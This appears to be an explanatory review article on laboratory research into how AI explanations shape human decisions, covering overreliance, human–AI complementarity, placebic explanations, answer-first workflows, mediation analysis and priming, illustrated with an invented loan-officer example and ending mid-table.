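# How AI explanations affect human decisions: self-monitoring, priming and trust calibration in the laboratory

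## AI advice, explanations and the decisions people make with them

Doctors, judges, recruiters and bank staff increasingly make decisions after seeing a computer's recommendation. Researchers call a decision AI-assisted when an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends an answer and a person who has seen the recommendation has the final say. (In delegation, the person hands the case to the AI without seeing its answer first.) Many such systems also display an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave its answer or how it generally reaches its answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have run well over a hundred experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and many of them test whether explanations help people decide well.

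Suppose a shopkeeper applies to a bank for a loan. The loan officer's screen shows his income, debts and payment history, along with a prediction that he will probably default, made by a model trained on the bank's earlier loans. The main reasons are listed below the prediction. His high debt relative to income and two missed card payments raised the predicted risk, while his nine years in business lowered it. The officer decides whether to grant the loan and is responsible for the result. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) uses credit assessment as one example of what AI and people could each contribute. The AI can quickly draw on vast amounts of data, and the person can identify sensitive cases and apply her own judgement of the risk.

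### Kinds of explanation

The officer's list of reasons is a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each input contributed to the AI's answer. For images, the usual version is a saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of the picture mattered most. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the model would have predicted repayment if the applicant had owed 6,000 dollars less. An example-based explanation presents similar cases, such as four past applicants with similar figures who also defaulted. A narrative explanation gives the reasons in prose, usually written by a language model. The language model may turn a list of feature weights into sentences, or it may both make the prediction and write the justification.

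Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as the one about the shopkeeper. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, for instance a chart showing that debt counts for more than income across all applicants. As Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes, some models are simple enough to read directly, while others need a separate procedure that works out an explanation afterwards. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

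### When to follow the advice

Whether the loan officer should follow the AI depends on which of them is right. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues set out the possible cases for physicians who use diagnostic software, and the same cases apply to the loan officer.

| | Officer's own view is right | Officer's own view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | They agree. Keep the decision. | They disagree. Change the decision and accept the advice. |
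| **AI is wrong** | They disagree. Keep the decision and reject the advice. | They agree on the wrong answer. Only a further check could reveal the error. |

Overreliance means following wrong advice (the bottom row), and underreliance means rejecting right advice (the top row). Jussupow and colleagues call the bottom right cell the worst case, because when the officer and the AI agree, nobody has a reason to look again. This cell is also awkward for researchers, because the officer agrees with wrong advice but would have made the same mistake without it. An experimenter can know this only by recording her answer before she sees the AI's.

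The officer cannot see which row she is in, only whether the AI agrees with her. In the two cells where they disagree, the right responses are opposite, so a general resolution to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Experience does not reliably prevent these errors either. Jussupow and colleagues cite earlier work on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in between 33% and 48% of cases.

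### Teams that outperform both members

A bank could judge the officer and her AI by either of two standards. The easier one requires the pair to do better than the officer alone. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she can meet this standard by always agreeing with it, but Steyvers and Kumar observe that it is then unclear why she should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. The harder standard requires the pair to do better than either the officer or the AI alone, which researchers call complementarity or human–AI synergy.

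People working with an AI are sometimes more accurate than either would be alone, and sometimes less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so using the AI by itself would have been more accurate. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

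Complementarity is possible because people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone because their errors partly cancelled out. A formula can combine judgments in this way, but the loan officer has to do it in her head. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two ways this can fail. The AI may be so much better than she is, or its errors so similar to hers, that no combination of the two could be more accurate than the better one alone. Or a combination could have been more accurate, but she relied on the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations are a proposed remedy for the second failure.

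### What explanations add on average

Explanations are meant to help because the officer can see why the model predicts default and judge whether the reasons hold for this applicant. If the model put a lot of weight on the two missed payments, and she knows they were the bank's own clerical error, she has good grounds to override the prediction.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps people make more accurate decisions. Of 300 online participants, some judged whether a person earned above a certain income, and others judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a simple if-then rule explaining it. On the income task, participants who saw the prediction were more accurate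 than those who worked alone, but adding the rule made no statistically significant further difference. On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show much the same thing. They express effects as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine usable articles. People with an AI and an explanation did clearly better than people without help (0.59, from 33 comparisons). Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's prediction was 0.07, from 11 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. This range is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm.

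Vaccaro and colleagues examined more broadly how well human–AI pairs perform, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The pairs outperformed people working alone by an average effect size of 0.64, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Including an explanation did not significantly change either figure, and they suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention.

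The newer synthesis by Haag covers 27 articles and gives a more precise estimate. Explanations improved accuracy over the prediction alone by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This effect is statistically significant but very small. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, where individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, it would amount to roughly one extra correct decision in a hundred. The true effect may be even smaller, because studies with a low risk of bias showed a non-significant effect of only 0.05, whereas those with a high risk showed 0.28. Feature-based explanations did slightly better (0.11) than example-based (0.07) and counterfactual ones (−0.02), but chance could easily account for these differences. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, in which null or even harmful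 effects were quite common.

Whether explanations help may depend on feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and noted which experiments told participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people had both, the pair tended to do better (0.30), although the interval around that figure includes zero. An effect of feedback is plausible, since people can hardly learn which explanations to believe if they never find out who was right. But no experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so some other feature of those studies could be responsible. Feedback also doesn't guarantee a benefit, as shown by Alufaisan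 and colleagues, who gave it after every decision. It is harder to get outside the laboratory, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have done so.

### Why averages cannot show what happens in the mind

Very different behaviour can produce the same average, so the averages don't show that explanations have almost no effect.

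Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the officer handles ten applications, the AI is right about seven, and she follows it on seven. If she follows the seven correct predictions and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she follows all three wrong predictions and overrides three correct ones, only four of her decisions are correct. She agrees with the AI 70% of the time in both cases.

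Accuracy is just as ambiguous. Imagine two explanations, each of which leads her to six correct decisions out of ten:

- With one, she follows the AI on only three applications, and it is right about all of them. She overrides the other seven, correctly in three cases and wrongly in four.
- With the other, she follows the AI on nine applications, including all three that it gets wrong. Her single override is a mistake.

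The first explanation leaves her too sceptical of the AI's advice but never misled by it, while the second leads her to accept almost all of it. Comparing mean accuracy would show no difference between the two explanations.

Accuracy can even rise without an improvement in judgement. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right and *A* the share of its advice that the officer follows. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong, her expected accuracy is *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4*A*. If an explanation makes her follow 90% of the advice instead of 50%, her expected accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, even though she doesn't understand the applicants any better. An explanation that only made people more compliant would therefore look helpful in an experiment with a reasonably good AI.

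*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 participants. People followed an AI more often when its predictions came with a neutrally worded narrative, but their accuracy did not detectably change, apparently because they also followed more of the wrong predictions.

Even a complete record of which advice the officer followed would not show why she followed it. Suppose she was about to grant the loan, read the explanation, and correctly refused. The explanation may have pointed to the debt she had overlooked. She may have come to doubt her own reading of small-business accounts, or decided that the model was good with cases like this one. Or she may have found the reasons convincing and never checked them. The data would be the same in each case, but she would behave differently on the next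 application that the AI gets wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses a similar uncertainty, whether explanations improve decisions beyond what the prediction does alone or mainly affect confidence, by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages.

### The case for psychological experiments

Psychologists have long faced this kind of problem. As Taylor and Taylor (2020) point out in *Artificial cognition*, the human mind is a black box because researchers can observe what goes in and what comes out but not the processes that connect them. Psychologists have inferred those processes from behaviour since at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders used response times to identify stages of mental processing. He compared tasks that differed by one mental step and took the difference in time as a measure of that step. In general, an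 experimenter changes one thing in the input, holds the rest constant, and checks whether behaviour changes as a falsifiable hypothesis predicts.

Taylor and Taylor want researchers to apply this method to AI systems, whose inner workings are also too complicated to understand by inspection. They argue that explanations of AI behaviour need causal evidence, and they give the example of a refused loan. Telling an applicant that the bank's AI probably turned him down over a few low scores is not enough unless the claim comes from a causal model that has survived attempts to refute it.

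The same argument applies to the officer, because "the explanation helped because it drew her attention to the debt" is also a causal claim about a black box. Asking her won't settle whether it is true. Taylor and Taylor quote Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, on the finding that people often decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may not be the true one. Steyvers and Kumar make a related case for cognitive modelling, which uses mathematical models of the decision process to estimate beliefs and strategies that behaviour does not directly reveal.

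Experiments might detect the loan officer's reasoning about the task, such as weighing debt against income, and also her metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of that reasoning. Metacognition includes self-monitoring, or judging how well she is doing ("I often misread seasonal businesses"), and, when an AI assists her, system monitoring, or judging how well the AI is doing ("it can't have seen many florists"). Jussupow and colleagues studied both in 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians who diagnosed cases with an AI that was sometimes wrong. From think-aloud records, interviews and questionnaires, they concluded that wrong diagnoses often resulted from lapses in self-monitoring or system monitoring. Some physicians based their decisions on beliefs rather than the patient's data, and some searched for information too superficially. Such qualitative evidence is better at suggesting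 mechanisms than at testing them.

Several mechanisms are now in contention, and more than one may be at work in the same decision:

- An explanation makes certain inputs stand out, in the present case and in later ones (content priming).
- What people hear about the AI beforehand changes how they interpret its advice (expectation priming).
- The AI's answer pulls a person's own estimate towards it (anchoring).
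- An explanation exposes gaps in a person's reasoning and so corrects her view of her own ability.
- Help from the AI makes people overrate themselves, because they take its competence for their own.
- An explanation contains clues about whether the AI is right in the case at hand, which lets people adjust their trust.
- An explanation changes how much effort it takes to check the advice, and with it how often people bother.
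- Fluent prose persuades people whether or not the advice is right.

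## How experiments separate one mental process from another

In an invented example, a bank tests how its loan officers respond to a list of reasons for a model's predictions. Half the officers, chosen at random, see only the predictions and follow 70% of them. The other half also see the reasons and follow 78%. Because the officers were assigned at random, the bank can conclude, within sampling error, that the reasons caused the rise, but not how they caused it.

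Several of the mechanisms already listed could have produced the extra eight points. The reasons may have redirected the officers' attention, lowered their confidence in their own judgement, raised their trust in the model, led them to check the applicant's accounts less often, or persuaded them.

Agreement rises in all of these cases, but each process also predicts a change in something else that the bank could measure.

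| Process | Further measurement | What should happen if this process caused the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected attention | How much each input counts in an officer's later decisions, made without the AI | The inputs that the list highlighted count for more |
| Lower self-confidence | Her forecast of her own score on the next ten applications | It falls, while her forecast of the model's score stays the same |
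| Higher trust | Her estimate of the model's accuracy, and her agreement with later predictions that come without reasons | Both rise |
| Less checking | How often she opens the accounts | It falls, and she misses errors that the accounts would have revealed |
| Persuasion | Her agreement when the same reasons come in plainer or more polished wording | It rises with the polish |

One process can also trigger another. An officer who loses confidence in her own judgement may stop opening the accounts, and the bank would find two changes with one cause. Some experiments measure self-confidence through behaviour, by letting people delegate cases to the AI before they see its answers.

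The cheapest further measurement is to count agreement separately for right and wrong advice. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. With feature-based explanations the figure was 62.5%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines a larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations raised performance when the AI was right, lowered it when the AI was wrong, and made no observable difference overall. This pattern counts against the idea that explanations helped people spot errors. It fits higher trust, less checking or persuasion, and cannot tell them apart. (In the terms of signal detection theory, people's response bias changed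 and their discrimination did not.)

### What each comparison removes

An experiment measures an effect as a difference between groups, so anything the groups have in common cancels out. The choice of comparison group therefore determines which effect the experiment measures.

A group that works without AI shows what people can do on their own. Comparing it with a group that sees the AI's predictions measures the value of the advice, and comparing that second group with one that also sees explanations measures the value of the explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues used all three groups. Without the predictions-only group, they would have credited their if-then rules with an improvement that the predictions alone had produced. In their data, the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of a participant's accuracy. Participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent,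 and the rules did not significantly change how well they did so.

Even the comparison with a prediction-only group can mislead, because following a good AI more often raises accuracy by itself. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), local explanations improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy, which contradicted an earlier study by Lai and Tan. The paper attributes the discrepancy to Lai and Tan's AI, which outperformed people by such a large margin that trusting it more, even indiscriminately, was enough to improve the results. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants.

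In a less common condition, participants see the explanation but not the prediction. If loan officers decide as well with the reasons alone as with the reasons and the prediction together, it is probably the information about the applicant that helps them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this condition with decisions about nutrition and found that people who saw only the explanations learned more than people who also saw the recommendations. However, the explanation can reveal the hidden prediction, as when four of the five listed reasons count against the applicant.

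### Empty explanations

Even a worthless explanation fills part of the screen, takes time to read, and makes the system look as if it had grounds for its answer. Researchers separate these effects from those of the content by using an empty or "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters asked 120 people about to use a photocopier at a New York university to let them go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush) and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed with no reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.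 Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours by following a script, in which any reason will do, but consider the reason when asked for a larger favour.

The study cannot prove that any "because" works, although many later writers have cited it as proof. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that, across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The evidence that it works only for small favours is also weak, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. The post quotes a partial replication by Folkes (1985), who did not find the effect. People in her studies complied less when the reason was selfish ("because I don't want to wait"), so they were evidently paying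 attention to it. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, ten in each group, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. One group saw no explanations. Another read real ones, about calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. The third read empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height because the algorithm "takes them into account". On nearly all the questions about trust, the median answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten did in each of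 the other groups.

With ten people per group, this is only a hint. The empty text also had some content. It promised that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the group without explanations never read this promise. Three of the people who turned the salad down said they had been aware of it. Eiband and colleagues' methodological advice is sounder than their finding. They suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones, as well as with none, before attributing an effect to the content.

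An empty explanation can also do harm, which makes the real one look better than it is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If loan officers follow a model more with real explanations than with empty ones, the real explanations may have made them follow it more, or the empty ones may have made them follow it less. A third group that sees no explanations is needed to find out which.

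*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used all three conditions but had two language models make the decisions. Accuracy was 45% without an explanation, 48% with a real one and 46% with an empty one, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Such a test may show whether an explanation contains usable information, but it doesn't show how people react when something merely looks like a reason.

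### Wrong explanations for right advice

Experimenters can also keep the advice correct and falsify the explanation. For example, the model may correctly predict that an applicant will default on a loan, while the screen gives the false reason that florists rarely repay. A loan officer who treats the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality will decide as well as before. If she uses its content, the false reason may mislead her about this applicant or the next.

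In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. The second result is more informative because people no longer had advice to follow, so changes in reliance could not explain their lower accuracy. They had either learned something false or learned less.

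Most experiments of this type measure only people's accuracy with the AI present. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), for example, 136 people identified birds, and incorrect explanations reduced their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a drop like this could reflect a loss of trust in the AI, or a change in how far people follow it, rather than misunderstanding.

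### Answering before or after the AI

In a one-step workflow, people see the advice straight away. In a two-step workflow, they record their own answer, then see the advice and give a final answer. The extra step shows how much of the agreement is coincidence. If a share *m* of first answers already match the AI's, and people switch to the AI's answer in a share *s* of the remaining cases, agreement is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*, assuming that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. Suppose 60% of the loan officers' first answers match the model's predictions. If explanations produce a modest rise in agreement, from 70% to 78%, the rate at which officers switch when they disagree with the model has risen much more, from 25% to 45%.

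However, answering first may alter the process under study. An officer who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought hard enough to notice where the model went wrong. Some designers recommend the two-step workflow for this reason, as a "cognitive forcing" device that makes people think before they take advice. In an earlier study, veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less often.

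Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two workflows. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the data of 298. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. In a two-by-two design, they saw the AI's prediction either at once or after giving their own answer, with or without an explanation. The explanation listed the three facts in the record that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in colour. The researchers simulated the AI and had it get four of the 15 students wrong, for an accuracy of 73%, because people in a pilot study had scored 70% without help. Participants got no feedback on individual decisions and earned a flat £3.

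Answering first increased overreliance, with and without explanations. The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step workflow as in the one-step workflow (a coefficient of 0.46 on the log-odds scale, p = .001). Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. In the two-step groups, people's first answers were 67% accurate. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's accuracy on its own.

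Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 after the last student. In the two-step workflow, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step workflow, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. These differences are small, and the contrast between the workflows was statistically significant, but the overall effect of explanations was not. Even so, a team that used only one workflow might have reported that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which workflow it used.

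Trust also predicted behaviour poorly. Its correlation with agreement was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. People who rated their knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust than others but relied on the AI just as much. If the bank's officers said they trusted the model more after reading its reasons, that alone would be weak evidence that trust had produced the extra eight points.

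A second study from 2026 seems to contradict the result on overreliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In the experiment closest to a two-step workflow, 86 people judged some pairs without help and some with the advice on screen from the start. For the rest, they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. Accuracy when they answered first was 93.2%, slightly above the model's but not significantly different from accuracy with immediate advice. People were harder to sway when they answered first, whether the advice was right or wrong. They rejected 41% of the right advice that contradicted them, and they switched to a wrong answer in only 0.9% of all trials. With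 immediate advice, they accepted a wrong answer in 2.1%.

The contradiction largely disappears once both studies count overreliance in the same way. In a further 1.9% of trials, people's first answer happened to match the model's error, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to reconsider. Together with the switches, people ended up sharing the model's mistake in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. Spillner and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance. By that measure, answering first went with more overreliance in both studies. Kokje and colleagues note that the result reverses if they exclude the coincidental errors. But this removes the most deceptive faces from one condition and leaves them in the other, where people didn't record a first answer. Each person also saw only three wrong predictions per condition,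 so none of these figures is very reliable.

Two other experiments in the same study let people decide whether to see more information. In one, 80 people could call up the advice with a keypress, and did so in 27% of the trials that offered the option. They then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. In the other, 77 people always saw the model's verdict and could call up a score for how similar the faces were. They did so in 13% of the trials that offered it, and then agreed with the model less. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for advice when they were unsure and for the score when they doubted the model. If so, a researcher who compares trials with and without a request learns more about the state of mind that led to the request than about the effect of the information.

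### Watching the decision being made

Process measures record what happens between the advice and the decision. Response time is the easiest to collect. If the loan officers check the advice less when it comes with reasons, they should decide faster, although reading the reasons also takes time and may hide the difference. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before they could decide, to encourage them to read the explanation. A minimum wait gives everyone time to read, but it also makes response time less useful for identifying who read the explanation.

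An eye tracker, which records where people look and for how long, is better suited to questions about attention. It could show whether officers spend longer looking at an applicant's debts when the list mentions them. But officers may look at a figure without giving it weight, so the bank would also need to vary the debts across applications and see whether the decisions change.

Thinking aloud reveals reasoning that clicks and eye movements don't record. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of methods, describes it as a rich source of information about how people understand a system, but one that requires a great deal of transcription and analysis. Asking people afterwards is quicker, but they may overestimate how well they understood. Thinking aloud may also make people slower and more careful than they would be in their normal work.

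A well-chosen response option can show whether people check the AI's advice. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people either used the AI's verdict or chose to do more research. They then marked what they had based the decision on, such as the verdict, the AI's stated certainty, the explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. The experiment also varied whether the AI was right and how certain it appeared. Researchers can therefore test whether people who say they used the explanation respond differently to right and wrong advice.

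### Mediation analysis

When an explanation raises agreement, researchers often use a mediation analysis to try to show that it did so by raising trust. Trust is the mediator, the step through which the effect is supposed to pass. The simplest version uses three quantities: the explanation's total effect on agreement (*c*), its effect on trust (*a*), and the difference in agreement that goes with one more point of trust among people who saw the same display (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part that supposedly runs through trust, and the remainder, *c* − *a* × *b*, is the direct effect.

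Suppose the reasons raise the loan officers' trust by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and each additional point of trust is associated with 10 percentage points more agreement. The indirect effect is 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points, so half of the rise of eight percentage points in agreement would seem to come from trust.

Because the bank randomised the reasons, *a* and *c* are estimates of cause and effect. The estimate of *b* is less secure because the bank did not randomise trust. Some officers happen to think like the model. They agree with it more often, and they also trust it more because it keeps confirming their views. Even if trust had no influence on anyone's decisions, these officers would score high on both trust and agreement, so *b* could still come out at 10 and the analysis would still assign half the effect to trust. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise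 without correcting this error. To read *a* × *b* as a causal effect, the bank has to assume that agreement does not itself produce trust and that nothing left out of the analysis affects both.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have trusted the AI because its predictions matched their intuitions. Participants completed the questionnaire after all 15 decisions, so the correlation of 0.25 between trust and agreement could reflect an effect in either direction. Asking about trust during the task, as *Adjust for Trust* did, helps establish which came first, but a third factor could still influence both.

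Manipulating the supposed mediator is more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) did this for the effort of checking. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and the researchers varied how much effort it took to verify its answer and how much people gained by doing so, partly through the difficulty of the maze. They also tried to limit the influence of trust by giving the AI no human traits and telling participants nothing about its accuracy. The bank could similarly place the applicant's accounts either next to the prediction or several screens away. If the reasons raise agreement only when the accounts are hard to reach, reduced checking becomes a much better explanation than higher trust. Trust may still change without those cues, since people also judge an AI by the mistakes they catch.

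### When the laboratory creates the result

An experiment may correctly identify a mental process and still poorly predict how people decide in a bank, because the process depends on how the experiment was set up.

Researchers like to simulate the AI's errors so that every participant sees enough of them and the AI is not far better than the participants. But real models make systematic errors. A bank's model might regularly misjudge seasonal businesses, and a loan officer could learn this from its explanations. Spillner and colleagues chose their AI's errors at random and acknowledge that their explanations therefore could not have revealed any systematic weakness. Kokje and colleagues used a real model, but it made too few errors to study.

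Learning the right answer can change what people believe about both themselves and the AI. Spillner and colleagues withheld feedback, which keeps those beliefs from shifting during the task but also lets people go on trusting or doubting the AI for reasons that experience might have corrected. Pay matters because people with nothing at stake may not bother to think. Spillner and colleagues considered whether this could explain their result and argued that it would have had the opposite effect. Careless people would accept whatever the AI suggested in the one-step workflow and stick to their first answer in the two-step workflow, so answering first should have appeared to reduce overreliance.

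Long series of trials may also encourage people to stop thinking. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation with an AI's help. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. In the single-session groups, the estimated share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

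Either boredom or growing trust in the AI would explain both trends, and practice alone could make people faster. Zhang and colleagues tried to find the cause by giving some participants the same biographies in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance was no lower in these groups, and agreement and speed changed in the same way. But the participants found so many sessions annoying, so the design may not have reduced their boredom, and the cause remains unclear. Whatever it is, an average over 50 trials combines attentive early decisions with hasty later ones, and a loan officer who sees a handful of applications a day may decide only as participants did in the early trials.

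Many studies replace the decision with a proxy task, such as guessing the AI's output from its explanation. They assume that people who can predict an AI will also know when to follow it. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared such a task with real AI-assisted decisions about food and found that results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decisions. Participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either.

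Predicting an AI's output may not measure how well a person understands the AI. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlighted regions that marked what the AI had relied on. The highlighting was 100% correct for some people and 85%, 70% or 55% correct for others. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but even at 100% only some predicted well. Some of the people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

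## Explanations as primes: what they make people attend to

In cognitive psychology, priming means that earlier exposure to something makes related content easier to process. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor". This doesn't require them to believe anything new, and the effect often fades quickly.

An explanation might work the same way. Suppose the loan officer has just read that missed payments counted heavily against one applicant. When she opens the next file, she may notice missed payments sooner and give them more weight, even without an explanation that mentions them.

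### Priming, anchoring and learning

Anchoring occurs when a first value or answer pulls a later judgement towards it. For example, an officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 40% on her own might settle on 60% after seeing the model's estimate of 80%. This can happen whichever facts she looks at.

In the classic anchoring experiments, the anchor is an arbitrary number, so any pull towards it is an error. Because an AI's answer usually contains information, Collins questions whether the label fits in his blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* He cites an argument from 2015 that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be an efficient use of limited mental effort. An officer who moves halfway towards the answer of a model that is usually right may be acting sensibly. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter would have to show that the officer moves further than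 the model's accuracy justifies.

Learning changes what a person believes, which priming need not do. If the officer learns from a series of explanations that missed payments predict default better than she had thought, she will probably still think so next month, and she could say so if asked.

Researchers on explanations often use "priming" loosely. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, define it as the influence of a preceding stimulus on a decision, which is close to the psychologists' meaning. But they also suggest that showing analysts only the images a classifier is unsure about may end up "priming analysts to mistrust the system". Analysts who see a system struggle and then distrust it have drawn a conclusion from evidence. Other researchers use the word for highlights on the case at hand, where the highlight and the fact appear together. These direct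 attention, much as underlining does, and are priming in the strict sense only if they affect how people read later cases. (Expectation priming, which comes from what people hear about the AI beforehand, is a separate matter.)

### How a highlight could change a decision

In the proposed mechanism, the explanation marks some of the facts, and the officer looks at those facts first or for longer. They then count for more in her judgement, and the other facts count for less because her attention is limited. This last effect is the least certain, since she may read the whole file anyway.

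Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, express this idea as an equation for people who see highlights but not the AI's recommendation. They start with how a person decides without help. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1 and a weight, and the sum *s* of the values times their weights is converted into a probability:

*H*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The person answers "yes" if *H* is above 0.5, which happens when *s* is positive. The explanation divides the facts into highlighted ones, with sum *a*, and the rest, with sum *b*. The person now answers "yes" if

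*δ* × *H*(*a*) + (1 − *δ*) × *H*(*b*) > 0.5

Here *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the share of attention going to the highlighted facts. At 0.5, the decision is the same as without the explanation, because *H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*) exceeds 1 exactly when *a* + *b* is positive. (This holds for a single set of weights. The full model averages over a range of plausible weights, which Li and colleagues estimated from people who worked without AI.)

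Suppose the officer gives three facts the following weights when judging whether the shopkeeper will default. The explanation highlights the shopkeeper's debt and missed payments.

| Fact | Value | Officer's weight | Contribution | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Missed payments | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Years in business | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | No |

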